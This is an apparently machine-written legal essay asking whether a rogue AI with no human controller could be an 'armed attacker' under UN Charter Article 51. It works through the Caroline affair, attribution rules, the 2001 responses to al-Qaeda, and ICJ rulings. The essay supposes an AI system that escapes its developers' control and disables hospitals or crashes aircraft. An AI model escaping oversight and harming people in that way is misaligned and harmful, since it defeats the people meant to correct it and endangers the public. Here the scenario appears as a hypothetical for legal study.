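# Whether an AI system with no human controller could count as an armed attacker under international law

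## The law of self-defence and what is meant by an AI with no human controller

International law lets a state decide on its own to use armed force in very few situations, and self-defence is the most important of them. The rules on self-defence come from the 1945 Charter of the United Nations and from customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. States developed these rules with other states in mind, and many later applied them to armed groups, though this was much disputed. It is an open question whether the rules could also cover an attack by an AI system that nobody directs.

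The right of self-defence arises when an "armed attack" occurs, and lawyers disagree about whether such an attack must be committed by a state, by an organised group, or at least by a human being. Self-defence against an AI system also raises a question about territory, because the system runs on computers located in some country. A state that bombs those computers uses force inside that country, whose government may have had nothing to do with the attack. So even a lawyer who accepts that an AI system can commit an armed attack still has to explain why the victim may use force on the territory of a state that did not attack it.

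### When a state may use force in self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter obliges all members to refrain from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The duty is owed by states to other states. A gang that fires rockets over a border commits many crimes but does not breach Article 2(4), and neither would an AI system.

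Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" where an armed attack occurs "against a Member of the United Nations". ("Collective" means that other states may come to the victim's aid.) The victim must therefore be a state. The article does not specify who the attacker must be, and much of the modern dispute concerns that omission. The state-only reading permits self-defence only against an attack by a state, or one that the law counts as a state's. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, calls this the traditional approach and argues against it, though the International Court of Justice has described the right in similar terms. The author-neutral reading, which he defends, defines an armed attack by what happens, regardless of who causes it.

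Article 51 sets two further limits. The defending state must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts only until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". The Council itself may act under Article 39 on any "threat to the peace", even without an armed attack or a state behind the threat. If the Council authorised force against an uncontrolled AI system, or if the government of the country where the system ran consented to the operation, nobody would have to decide whether a machine can be an armed attacker. But any of the five permanent members can veto authorisation, and governments do not always consent, so the question matters when a state wants to act without either.

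Customary law applies alongside the Charter. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, decided a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States over its support for the contra rebels. An American reservation prevented the court from applying the Charter directly, so it applied custom, and held that the customary rules on force continue to exist separately even where a treaty covers the same subject. Several conditions on self-defence come from custom, including necessity and proportionality, which Article 51 does not mention.

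A use of force is an armed attack only if its scale and effects make it serious. This is the International Court of Justice's test in the Nicaragua case, as summarised in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026). A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force, such as a minor border clash, without having the right to reply with force. The United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. On the majority view, an AI system that stole files or took over other people's computers would fall well short of the threshold, but one that caused deaths by disabling hospitals or crashing aircraft might reach it.

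The right to use force also depends on timing. A victim may clearly respond while an attack is going on. Once a single attack has ended and no other is in sight, a late response looks like a reprisal, which the law forbids. If the attack is part of a longer campaign, there is room for force to prevent the next one. Scholars disagree mainly about attacks that have not begun. Several allow force against an imminent attack, but Roscini notes that others still contest this. He would in any case require that the attack be unavoidable and so close that no time remains for alternatives. In his view, neither Article 51 nor state practice supports force against a merely possible attack. That rules out much of what a government might want to do about an uncontrolled AI system, since the fact that a system is very dangerous would not by itself give the government a right to bomb it before it has attacked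 anyone.

Necessity means that nothing short of force would protect the victim. The victim does not have to try the alternatives first if it can reasonably expect them to fail. Roscini lists negotiation, economic sanctions, law-enforcement operations and, against cyberattacks, technical defences that do not amount to force. Negotiation and sanctions may be useless against software, though they could still work on the government of the country where it runs. Law enforcement and technical defences would matter more. If a hosting company can cut the power, or the local police can seize the machines in time, a missile strike is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

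Proportionality limits how much force the victim may use. Some decisions of the International Court of Justice compare the response with the attack. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the court found that the United States had responded disproportionately by destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after the mining of one American warship, which had not sunk and on which nobody had died. Most scholars now compare the response with its purpose, which must be to halt and repel the attack, not to punish it. The force should also, in principle, stay within the areas from which the attack comes. In 2005 the court held against Uganda because its troops had seized airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres beyond its border with Congo. It is far from clear how this condition would apply to software with copies in a dozen countries, each of which would be a separate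 territorial state entitled to an explanation for any force used there.

### The Caroline incident of 1837

Lawyers usually trace necessity and proportionality to a night raid on the Niagara River. In 1837 Britain faced a rebellion in Canada, which it then ruled. That December armed men, many of them United States citizens, occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the river. James Green's *Book Review* of *Destroying the Caroline* (2018), a history of the affair by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, stresses that the occupiers also shelled the Canadian shore and boats on the river, which earlier accounts often missed. A small, privately owned American steamer, the Caroline, brought them men and weapons from Schlosser, New York.

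Colonel McNab, the local British commander, meant to destroy the steamer while it was at Navy Island. By nightfall on 29 December it had returned to Schlosser, in United States territory, and he decided to attack it there. According to Kearley's *Raising the Caroline* (1999), 23 Americans who had found no lodging in town were aboard besides the crew. The raiders set the steamer on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Kearley counts two dead. The crew's sworn statements establish one death, that of an American named Amos Durfee, and Forcese could not determine whether anyone else died.

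The governments argued about the raid for nearly five years. In January 1838 the American secretary of state, John Forsyth, wrote twice to the British minister in Washington, Henry Fox, to demand an explanation. According to the Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*, Fox passed on an account from the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada, who called the raid a necessary measure of self-defence. The American minister in London replied that British forces had been in no imminent danger. The dispute had cooled by 1839, but in November 1840 New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a British subject, and charged him with murder and arson for his alleged part in the raid. Britain objected that the raid was a public act for which no individual could be held responsible. A jury acquitted McLeod. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*,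 reports that in autumn 1841 the American general Winfield Scott put the risk of war at 50 per cent, a figure that Forcese thinks may be much too high.

Daniel Webster, Forsyth's successor, had by then written to Fox, on 24 April 1841, setting out what Britain would have to prove. He repeated the passage on 27 July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, the envoy Britain had sent to settle its disputes with the United States. Britain had to show a "necessity of self-defense" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Modern writers often quote those words but usually leave out what came next. *Docking the Caroline* (Green, 2006) prints the passage at length. Webster also wanted proof that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have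 waited for daylight or tried to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough.

Ashburton replied the next day. He wrote that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law", repeated Webster's formula word for word, and maintained that the facts met it as fully as in any similar case in history. He also acknowledged that the raid had violated United States territory and regretted that Britain had not explained itself and apologised at the time. The two sides agreed on the law and, in Waxman's phrase, reached an "agreement to disagree on the facts".

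These letters already contained both parts of the question about AI. The attackers of Canada were private persons, and Britain did not claim that the United States had sent them. Webster did not reply that self-defence is available only against states. He demanded proof of necessity, and so accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that private persons could create that necessity. The letters have limited value as a precedent, because in the 1830s a state needed no legal ground for going to war, and diplomats used "self-defence", "self-preservation" and "necessity" almost interchangeably. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, has twice classed the Caroline as a case of necessity rather than self-defence. Its reason, given in 1980, was that Webster's test did not depend on any aggression or other wrong by the state whose territory the British raiders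 had entered.

The territorial part is even clearer, because it was the subject of the United States' complaint. Webster called the use of force on American soil "of itself a wrong, and an offense to the sovereignty and dignity" of the country. Kearley argues from this that Webster meant his strict formula to apply only to force inside the territory of a state at peace, and that later writers were wrong to extend it to self-defence in general. Whether or not he is right about the formula's scope, Britain owed the United States a separate justification for crossing the river, and pointing to the men on Navy Island did not provide one.

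Part of that justification resembles the contested modern "unable or unwilling" test for strikes on armed groups abroad. In 1838 Sir George Arthur wrote to Lord Glenelg in London that the American authorities "were either unable or unwilling to prevent aggression against Canada". Britain, however, never based its case on a breach of duty by the United States. The US government had tried to restrain its citizens, but many people along the border sided with the rebels, and most of the regular army was busy elsewhere. A government can fail to stop an attack from its territory without being at fault, and the government of a country where an uncontrolled AI system happened to be running could easily be in that position.

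Scholars dispute how much the Caroline precedent is worth today. Green doubts that Webster's formula reflected the law of its time, since Britain had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 and the United States had marched into Spanish Florida a decade later, both on much looser grounds. He concludes that the formula does not itself state the modern law but remains very useful for understanding it. Forcese adds that the raid responded to an attack already weeks old, which makes it a poor authority for striking first. The Caroline is some evidence that an attacker need not be a state, but it is no evidence about an attacker that is not a person. Britain blamed human beings, who could be warned, and one could try to separate the guilty from the innocent.

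### When an attack counts as the act of a state

The rules of attribution determine when the law treats conduct as a state's own. A state is responsible for its organs, such as its army, and for bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. It is responsible for private conduct only under narrower conditions, which the International Law Commission set out in 2001 and Tsagourias examines. Article 8 of the Commission's text covers those who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires this control to be "effective" and has rejected the looser standard of "overall control". Tsagourias infers that the state's contribution must be indispensable to the attack, so that the state in effect causes it. Under Article 9, a state is responsible for a group that takes over government functions where official authority has broken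 down, and under Article 11, for an attack that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

These attribution rules are narrow. Tsagourias applies them to the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and finds no basis for attributing it to any state. The available information did not show that a state had instructed or effectively controlled Hamas, and the congratulations that Iran's president reportedly offered did not amount to adopting the attack as Iran's own. Separately, under the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state commits aggression if it sends armed bands against another state or is substantially involved in their attack, but this also requires some action by a state.

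An attack is not attributable to a state merely because it came from that state's territory. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that arms had reached rebels in El Salvador through Nicaraguan territory, but it refused to assume that Nicaragua was responsible. Small-scale traffic of that kind may well go on without the government's knowledge, and a government can overlook rented server time much more easily than a shipment of rifles. A state may have duties to stop harm that it knows is coming from its territory, but breaching those duties is a different wrong from committing the attack.

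### A state's AI, a private group's AI and a rogue AI

An autonomous weapon finds and strikes its targets by itself, but Roscini notes that human beings remain involved in developing and deploying even fully autonomous systems. If an army deploys the weapon, the law treats its use as an act of the state, because the army is an organ of that state. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed", and in December 2024 the General Assembly recalled that international law applies to military AI through every stage of its life cycle. If the scale and effects of the strike are grave enough, the state has therefore committed an armed attack. This is so even if the victim has great trouble proving who launched the weapon.

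An armed group or criminal gang may also use an AI system, for example to break into a power grid. The group is then the attacker, because people still chose the target, even though the software may have made the attack faster or cheaper. If a state effectively controls the group, the attack counts as that state's. If no state does, the victim faces the existing dispute over whether self-defence extends to non-state actors, and the answer will be the same as if the group had used explosives.

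A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and that no person or organisation directs or can stop. A product that misbehaves until the company shuts it down is not a rogue AI, because somebody can stop it. A homing missile in flight may be impossible to recall, but it is not a rogue AI either, because it is doing what the people who fired it wanted. Being able to stop a system here means having working control of it, such as a command it obeys or an account through which to shut it off. Being able to destroy the machines it runs on does not count, because an air force could presumably do that to any system, and no system would then meet the definition. Whether the territorial state's police could reach the machines in time is a question of necessity, which affects whether the victim may use force, not what kind of attacker it faces.

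Some cases will be hard to classify. People who release a harmful system on purpose and then lose control of it have still used it, at least for the harm they intended, and the rules on private groups fit them better. A system can also change category. If a government discovers a rogue AI on its territory and begins to direct it, or publicly adopts its attacks as the government's own, the later attacks may be attributable to that state under the ordinary rules. A state that has launched an attack with AI also has an obvious reason to claim that the system escaped, and the victim may be unable to check this for days or weeks. Roscini mentions difficulty with attribution among the circumstances that can excuse a delayed response, but a delay does more harm when the attack is still going on.

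Only a rogue AI raises a new question about who can be an armed attacker. When a state or a group uses an AI system, existing law applies to the people who use it, though some of the rules are disputed. A rogue AI has no such people behind it. On the state-only reading, there is then no right of self-defence, since no state has attacked or done anything that would make the attack its own. On the author-neutral reading, the right may survive, but supporters of that reading developed it for armed groups, whose members plan their attacks and mean to carry them out. Those supporters would have to show that the reading does not depend on the attacker's planning and intent.

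## The attacks of 11 September 2001 and self-defence against armed groups

Much of the case for self-defence against non-state actors rests on events in the autumn of 2001. On 11 September nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist organisation, hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. Al-Qaeda had its training camps in Afghanistan, where the Taliban controlled most of the country and let it stay. Only three states had recognised the Taliban, an Islamist movement, as the Afghan government. On 7 October American and British forces began to bomb both groups. The United States did not allege that the Taliban had ordered the hijackings, yet only a few governments called the bombing unlawful. Lawyers still disagree about what legal rule, if any, the other governments had accepted.

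### The responses of September and October 2001

On 12 September, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1368. In the preamble it recognised the inherent right of self-defence "in accordance with the Charter". In the numbered paragraphs it condemned the "terrorist attacks" and called them a threat to international peace and security, but nowhere in the resolution did it use Article 51's term, "armed attack". It also warned that those "responsible for aiding, supporting or harbouring the perpetrators" would be "held accountable". Nobody had yet officially identified the attackers. The United Nations press summary *Security Council Condemns, 'in Strongest Terms', Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001) reports that Secretary-General Kofi Annan condemned those who had planned the attack, "whoever they may be".

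Resolution 1373 followed on 28 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) gives the full text. The Council reaffirmed the right of self-defence, again only in the preamble. Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it bind all members, it required states to freeze terrorist funds, refrain from any support, "active or passive", and deny terrorists safe haven. No paragraph authorises force. Some lawyers have found an authorisation in the preamble's reference to the need to "combat by all means" the threat of terrorism, but the same clause requires those means to accord with the Charter, and the United States did not rely on that argument.

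NATO's members went further than the Council. Article 5 of their 1949 treaty treats an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. In NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2001), issued on 12 September, they agreed that Article 5 would cover the attack if it was "directed from abroad", without asking whether a state had directed it. On 2 October, after an American official, Frank Taylor, briefed them on the investigation, NATO (2001) announced that the attackers belonged to al-Qaeda, "protected by the Taleban regime in Afghanistan", and that the attack had been directed from abroad. Two days later the allies agreed on practical measures under Article 5, which they had never used before. NATO's *Statement to the Press* (2001) mentions ships for the eastern Mediterranean and early-warning aircraft.

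The foreign ministers of the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted two resolutions on 21 September. In *Terrorist Threat to the Americas* (OAS, 2001), the parties to the Rio Treaty, a mutual defence pact of 1947, declared the events "attacks against all American states" and promised each other assistance. The phrase echoes the treaty's Article 3, which concerns an armed attack "by any State", but the ministers named no state as the attacker. They also left out the word "armed" and cited "all the relevant provisions" instead of Article 3, so it is unclear whether they thought they were applying that article. The other resolution, *Strengthening Hemispheric Cooperation to Prevent, Combat, and Eliminate Terrorism* (OAS, 2001), called those who harbour the perpetrators "equally complicit in these acts".

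On 7 October the two states that had begun the bombing reported it to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires. In the *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 2001), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, invoked self-defence "following the armed attacks that were carried out against the United States". He wrote that al-Qaeda had a "central role" in the attacks, and that they had been "made possible by the decision of the Taliban regime" to let al-Qaeda use Taliban territory as a "base of operation", a policy the Taliban had refused to change. The targets were al-Qaeda's training camps and the Taliban's military installations. Negroponte added that self-defence might also require action against "other organizations and other States".

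The chargé d'affaires, Stewart Eldon (2001), wrote the British letter, titled *Carta de fecha 7 de octubre de 2001 dirigida al Presidente* in the UN's Spanish translation. He described al-Qaeda as an organisation that could carry out major attacks, had claimed responsibility for earlier ones against American targets, and had declared that it aimed to kill Americans and attack their allies. He said British forces were acting against al-Qaeda and the Taliban regime that supported it, in order to avert further attacks from the same source. Negroponte also wrote of preventing further attacks. Both governments needed this argument because the hijackings had ended almost four weeks earlier and the law forbids reprisals.

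### How state practice becomes custom

A rule of customary law forms only when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law permits or requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. A practice that states follow only from habit or policy does not create a rule. In a dispute about self-defence, the evidence includes the justification given by the state using force and the reactions of other states. The practice must be widespread and consistent but need not be old. In 1969 the International Court of Justice accepted that a custom could form in a short time if the practice was extensive and virtually uniform.

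Silence is harder to interpret. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react may show acceptance of a practice as law, but only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Article 51 is also a treaty provision, so later practice can guide its interpretation if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. For both custom and treaty interpretation, lawyers have to establish what states believed the law to be, as well as what they did.

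Some writers have described the events of 2001 as "instant custom", a sudden change in the law. Marxsen and Peters, in *Dilution of Self-Defence and its Discontents* (2019), set out the evidence on both sides. Those who believe the law changed point to the two resolutions, the international support for the United States, and the lack of any condemnation of the intervention. Critics reply that the Council mentioned self-defence without judging whether the strikes on Afghan territory were a lawful use of it. Dire Tladi, one critic, attributes the silence of many states to political restraint, which would not amount to *opinio juris*. The Council cannot change the Charter by itself, but Marxsen and Peters note that it would have helped a new interpretation to form if it had explicitly classified the threat as an armed attack.

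The critics are right that silence is weak evidence of agreement, because in October 2001 few governments wanted to lecture the United States about the limits of Article 51, whatever their lawyers thought. The NATO decision is stronger evidence, because nineteen governments took a formal position under a treaty clause that applies only to armed attacks. But they were a small share of the world's states, and most were close allies of the United States.

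States had used force against armed groups before 2001. Marxsen and Peters cite work by Christian Tams that traces examples back to the 1940s, but they add that these provoked hardly any legal debate. Early writers on the Charter mostly assumed that self-defence applied between states. In 2001, by contrast, many governments had to respond publicly, within days, to a claim of self-defence after an attack by a group. Even writers who welcomed a broader right were cautious about how far the law had moved. Claus Kreß, a German international lawyer, still placed this broader right in a "light grey" area in 2014, and the International Court of Justice did not settle the matter in its later decisions.

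### Whether al-Qaeda or Afghanistan was the attacker

On one account of the 2001 practice, states accepted that al-Qaeda had itself committed an armed attack. Negroponte's letter supports this. He described al-Qaeda as having the central role in the "armed attacks" and the Taliban only as having made them possible, and he listed "other organizations" separately from "other States" as possible targets of self-defence. NATO's condition that the attack come from abroad also supports it, since such an attack need not come from a foreign government. According to the United Nations, Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, spoke on 12 September of an "act of aggression from international terrorism". However, a speech of condolence is weak evidence of a legal opinion.

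The timing of resolution 1368 may also be evidence against the state-only reading. The Council recognised self-defence before anyone had established who the attackers were or whether a state had backed them. A defender of that reading can answer that the Council was restating a right that every state has, without deciding whether the United States could exercise it or against whom.

The harbouring account still requires a state attacker but relaxes the conditions for treating Afghanistan as one. Its supporters can cite Negroponte's emphasis on the Taliban's "decision", the choice of Taliban installations as targets, and the statements by the UN Security Council and the OAS about those who harbour terrorists. James Cunningham, an American diplomat, told the Council on 12 September that his country would make no distinction between the perpetrators and those who harboured them. In November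 the Council condemned the Taliban for letting al-Qaeda export terrorism from Afghanistan and for giving bin Laden "safe haven". De Wet notes in *The invocation of the right to self-defence in response to armed attacks* (2019) that the United States had already relied on harbouring in 1998, when it struck camps in Afghanistan and a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in Africa.

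The relaxation would have to be large. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice had held that even supplying weapons and logistical support was not an armed attack, and giving a group somewhere to live and train seems a lesser form of support. Marxsen and Peters conclude that Afghanistan did not have effective control over al-Qaeda, so the traditional criteria of attribution would not have allowed defensive action on its territory. The account also requires treating the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, though almost no state had recognised it. That step is easier, because a state can be responsible for the acts of those who in fact govern it.

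Most of the statements about harbouring are too weak to support this account. A government can be "accountable" for sheltering terrorists, and face sanctions or owe compensation, without having committed an armed attack. Resolution 1368 warns about harbouring in a paragraph about bringing people to justice. The OAS ministers called harbourers "equally complicit", but in the same resolution they urged states to study the "international legal repercussions" of harbouring. They are unlikely to have asked for that study if they had just agreed that harbouring terrorists made a government an armed attacker.

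Tsagourias does not find it settled that harbouring became a special rule of attribution after 2001. He adds that the United States may instead have been relying on "substantial involvement", the lower form of participation in the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression. His main objection is that if harbouring made the group's attack the act of the host state, the victim would be fighting that state, but in most cases the states using force have denied that they were doing so. Iran accused Iraq of training and financing Kurdish groups, then struck the groups and not Iraq. Israel said in 2006 that its operation in Lebanon was against the armed group Hezbollah, not Lebanon. Turkey said it supported Iraq's territorial integrity while attacking Kurdish fighters there.

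These later cases support the view that a group can be the attacker. Van Steenberghe, in *Self-Defence in Response to Attacks by Non-state Actors* (2010), also concluded that practice after 2001 confirmed a tendency to allow self-defence against attacks that non-state actors commit alone. But if al-Qaeda was the only attacker, it is not obvious why the United States could bomb the Taliban's armed forces. The United States could argue that those forces protected al-Qaeda and would have resisted any operation against it. That argument would justify destroying air defences near the camps much more easily than helping to overthrow the regime, as the United States went on to do.

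De Wet finds that states have lowered the degree of involvement that makes a government responsible for an armed attack, and that they also increasingly attribute attacks directly to groups, notably where the territorial state has lost control of the area. She proposes treating harbouring as a failure of due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent harm from its territory. The documents of 2001 are consistent with both explanations, because al-Qaeda's host knew about the group and refused to remove it. They are good evidence that many states accepted force after an attack by a group no state had directed, but much weaker evidence that they would have accepted the same force on the territory of a blameless state.

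### What the accepted cases had in common

The attackers of 2001 were human beings who belonged to an organisation. The organisation had declared a hostile purpose and had attacked before, and its enemies knew where it was based. The later cases of self-defence that other states largely accepted, such as the campaign against Islamic State, shared these features, even where governments disagreed about the rights of the territorial state.

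All five appear in the documents. NATO identified "individuals" who belonged to al-Qaeda. The United Nations' *Security Council Committee Concerning Afghanistan Issues List* reports that a UN sanctions committee added the organisation to its list under several aliases the day before the bombing began. Eldon described al-Qaeda's declared aims and earlier attacks, and Negroponte identified its base and training camps.

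These features matter because a customary rule extends only as far as the practice states have accepted as law. A lawyer could describe the precedent of 2001 as a rule about transnational terrorist organisations, armed groups in general, or any attacker. All three descriptions fit the facts, so the facts alone do not determine which one is the rule. Nobody in 2001 proposed self-defence against an attacker without human members. Under the International Law Commission's test, governments' failure to object to it is not evidence that they accepted it as law, because the circumstances did not call for a reaction.

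Some of the features probably served only as evidence for other legal conditions. Al-Qaeda's record and declared aims showed that more attacks were likely, which made force easier to present as necessary. Its organisation connected the dead hijackers to people who could attack again. Its known base let the defenders direct force at the source of the danger. A victim of a rogue AI might prove the same things in other ways. If the system were still disabling hospitals, for example, the victim would not need a declaration of hostile aims to show that the attack was continuing.

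Human membership is harder to set aside, because governments in 2001 assumed it in nearly everything they decided. In resolution 1373 the Council required states to bring "any person who participates" in terrorist acts to justice and to control the movement of terrorists across borders. The OAS ministers wanted individuals captured, extradited and punished. Negroponte wrote that the strikes would "prevent and deter" further attacks. Bombing a data centre might prevent an AI system from attacking, but it is much less clear that it would deter one. The practice of 2001 does not prove that an armed attacker must be human, but it does not support extending the right of self-defence to attacks by a rogue AI, so any argument for doing so must rest on the wording or purpose of Article 51.

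If the harbouring account is correct, the precedent is even less useful against a rogue AI. The Taliban knew that al-Qaeda was in Afghanistan and continued to shelter it despite the Security Council's repeated demands to hand over bin Laden. A government that does not know a rogue AI is running on rented servers in its territory has made no such decision. If the government learned of the system and refused to let anyone switch the servers off, its position would be closer to the Taliban's. But the victim's claim would then rest on the government's conduct, so the victim would not have to show that an AI system can be an armed attacker.

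## The International Court of Justice on attacks by non-state actors

Governments did not agree in 2001 on who can commit an armed attack, and lawyers on both sides have looked to the rulings of the International Court of Justice for an answer. Those who think only states can commit one rely mainly on three rulings: the 1986 judgment on American operations against Nicaragua, the 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the West Bank, and the 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in Congo. In all three, the court discussed self-defence in terms of attacks by states. But it has never had to judge a state that used force only against an armed group on another state's territory, and in 2005 it left open whether large-scale attacks by such groups give rise to a right of self-defence.

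### Nicaragua v. United States (1986)

In the early 1980s the United States mined Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base, and armed and trained the contra rebels. It claimed collective self-defence, mainly because Nicaragua was helping rebels in El Salvador. The court therefore had to decide when a state that works through armed bands commits an armed attack.

In paragraph 195 of its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice used Article 3(g) of the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression to define an armed attack, accepting that the article reflected customary law. Article 3(g) covers a state that sends "armed bands, groups, irregulars or mercenaries" to use force against another state, if their acts are as grave as an invasion or a bombardment, and also a state's "substantial involvement therein". Under the Court's definition, regular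 forces can commit an armed attack by crossing a border. A state can also commit one by sending armed bands into another country, if the scale and effects of the operation would have made it more than a frontier incident had regular troops carried it out. A state does not commit an armed attack by giving rebels weapons, or logistical or other support.

The court gave almost no reason for that last point, writing only that it "does not believe" that the concept of an armed attack extends that far. Some of the reasoning appears in the surrounding paragraphs, where the court classed help to rebels as, at most, a use of force below the threshold of an armed attack. Applying the same scale to the United States, it found that arming and training the contras was a use of force against Nicaragua, while merely giving them money was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. On this view, a state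 that arms rebels abroad may well break the law, but other states are not allowed to go to war over it.

The court held that the arms traffic to El Salvador, even at its peak, would not have been an armed attack even if the Nicaraguan government had been behind it. It held Nicaragua responsible for some incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984, but knew too little about them to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. The court also noted that El Salvador declared itself the victim of an armed attack only long after the American operations had begun, and that Honduras and Costa Rica never asked the United States to defend them. It rejected the American claim of collective self-defence by twelve votes to three.

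Paragraph 195 of the Nicaragua judgment, which lawyers often cite for the state-only reading, supports that reading only indirectly. The court wrote that an armed attack "must be understood as including" the sending of armed bands, which does not exclude other kinds of attack. The question before the court was also about a state, because the United States had used force against Nicaragua and had to show that Nicaragua was the attacker. Nobody asked the judges what a victim may do about a group that no state has sent.

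### The dissents of Schwebel and Jennings

The American judge Stephen Schwebel disputed both the facts and the law in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1986). He found that leaders of the Salvadoran insurgency had worked from Nicaragua and moved in and out of El Salvador with the Nicaraguan government's full support, and that Nicaragua had supplied them with arms, training, command facilities and sanctuary. He considered this substantial involvement within Article 3(g), which made Nicaragua an armed attacker. In his view, the victim did not have to prove that the rebels were Nicaragua's agents.

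Schwebel's best argument came from the drafting of the definition of aggression. Thirteen small and middle-sized states had proposed letting a state defend itself only against an "armed attack (armed aggression) by another State". A state attacked by bands that a foreign government had organised or supported could take reasonable steps to protect itself, but could not invoke self-defence against that government. The Soviet Union, and separately a group of six states including the United States and Britain, wanted the definition to cover such indirect attacks. The General Assembly left out the thirteen states' restrictions and adopted a definition that included Article 3(g). Schwebel complained that the court had in substance revived the proposal the Assembly had rejected.

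This history counts against the state-only reading, because governments had an explicit version of it before them and did not adopt it. But it falls well short of proving that they accepted the opposite. They were debating how far a state must answer for bands it supports, and even on Schwebel's account some foreign state had to be substantially involved. He also warned against making too much of the definition, which is a General Assembly resolution and not a treaty. His long quotation from Nicaragua's pleadings, in which Nicaragua argued that a state uses force unlawfully when it acts through irregulars, is weaker evidence. Much of that passage concerns the prohibition in Article 2(4), and the majority agreed that arming and training rebels could breach that prohibition. The dispute was over the higher threshold of an armed attack.

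Tsagourias agrees with Schwebel on the meaning of Article 3(g). He points out that the drafters replaced the phrase "open and active participation" with "substantial involvement", which is wider and can cover a state that merely tolerates a group. He reads the judgment as requiring, in practice, that the group be a de facto organ of the state or under its effective control. On that reading, the words "substantial involvement" add nothing, since a state with that much control would count as having sent the group anyway.

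Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, made a more limited objection in his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1986). He agreed that supplying weapons alone is not an armed attack. But he thought that a state which also provided logistical support, by moving, lodging and supplying troops, could be doing almost everything short of attacking with its own forces. He called the court's exclusion of such help "neither realistic nor just". The drafters of the Charter had expected the United Nations to deploy its own forces against aggression, but that plan had never come into effect. A strict definition of armed attack therefore left victims forbidden to respond with force and unable to count on the UN to do so for them.

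Jennings's point about the gap applies to any attacker, human or not, that the court's definition leaves out. But his argument is about the rule's consequences, and a government that fears abuse of self-defence can accept all of it and still prefer the gap. Jennings himself conceded that collective self-defence "lends itself to abuse" and sympathised with the majority's wish to define it strictly.

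### The Wall opinion (2004)

Israel began building a barrier in 2002, after a series of suicide bombings. Much of the route ran inside the West Bank, which Israel had occupied since 1967. In October 2003 Israel's ambassador told the General Assembly that the barrier was consistent with Article 51 and with the Security Council's resolutions of September 2001. In December the Assembly asked the court for an opinion on the legal consequences of building it. On 9 July 2004 the court advised, by fourteen votes to one, that building the barrier in occupied territory violated international law.

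The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004) deals with self-defence only in paragraph 139. The court quoted Article 51 and inferred that it recognises the right "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State". It observed that Israel did not claim that the attacks were imputable to a foreign state. As a second ground, it noted that Israel exercised control in the occupied territory and had itself said that the threat came from within that territory. The court considered this a different situation from the one the Security Council had contemplated in resolutions 1368 and 1373, so Israel could not rely on them. It concluded that Article 51 had no relevance to the case.

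The opening inference is the weakest part of the court's reasoning, because the court did not explain how it got from an article that does not specify who the attacker must be to the words "by one State". The British judge Rosalyn Higgins wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Higgins* that "nothing in the text" of the article limits self-defence to attacks by states. She traced the limit to the Nicaragua judgment and accepted it as the law as it stood, but maintained the reservations she had published as a scholar.

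The Dutch judge, Pieter Kooijmans, acknowledged that for more than fifty years lawyers had generally read Article 51 as concerning attacks by states, but agreed that its wording did not require this. The Security Council's resolutions of 2001 did not attribute the attacks to any state. Kooijmans regretted that the court had passed over this new element, though he thought it too early to assess its legal implications. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, likewise noted that the Council had not limited its resolutions to terrorism by states.

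The three judges disagreed about the second ground. Kooijmans thought it decisive. He reasoned that self-defence, as a rule of international law, concerns international events, and that an attack from territory the victim itself controls is not one. His view also has practical support, because an occupying power already has the authority and the duty to keep order in the territory it occupies. It can search houses and arrest suspects there without invoking Article 51, whereas a state attacked from abroad has no such powers across the border.

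Higgins found the second ground unpersuasive. She could not see why an occupying power should lose the right to defend its civilians at home against attacks from a territory it had not annexed and that was plainly "other than" Israel. She also thought it inconsistent for the court to treat Palestine as enough of an international entity to take part in the proceedings but not enough of one to be bound by the prohibition of armed attack. Buergenthal considered control irrelevant because the court itself treated the Green Line, the armistice line of 1949, as the boundary between Israel and the occupied territory, so an attack that crossed it came from outside Israel proper.

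Buergenthal cast the only vote against the opinion. He disagreed with the court over Article 51, but his main objection was that it should have declined to answer at all. In his explanation, reproduced in Daily Alert's *ICJ Dissent of Judge Thomas Buergenthal* (2004), he argued that the court could not judge the wall as a whole without the relevant facts about the attacks on Israel and its security needs.

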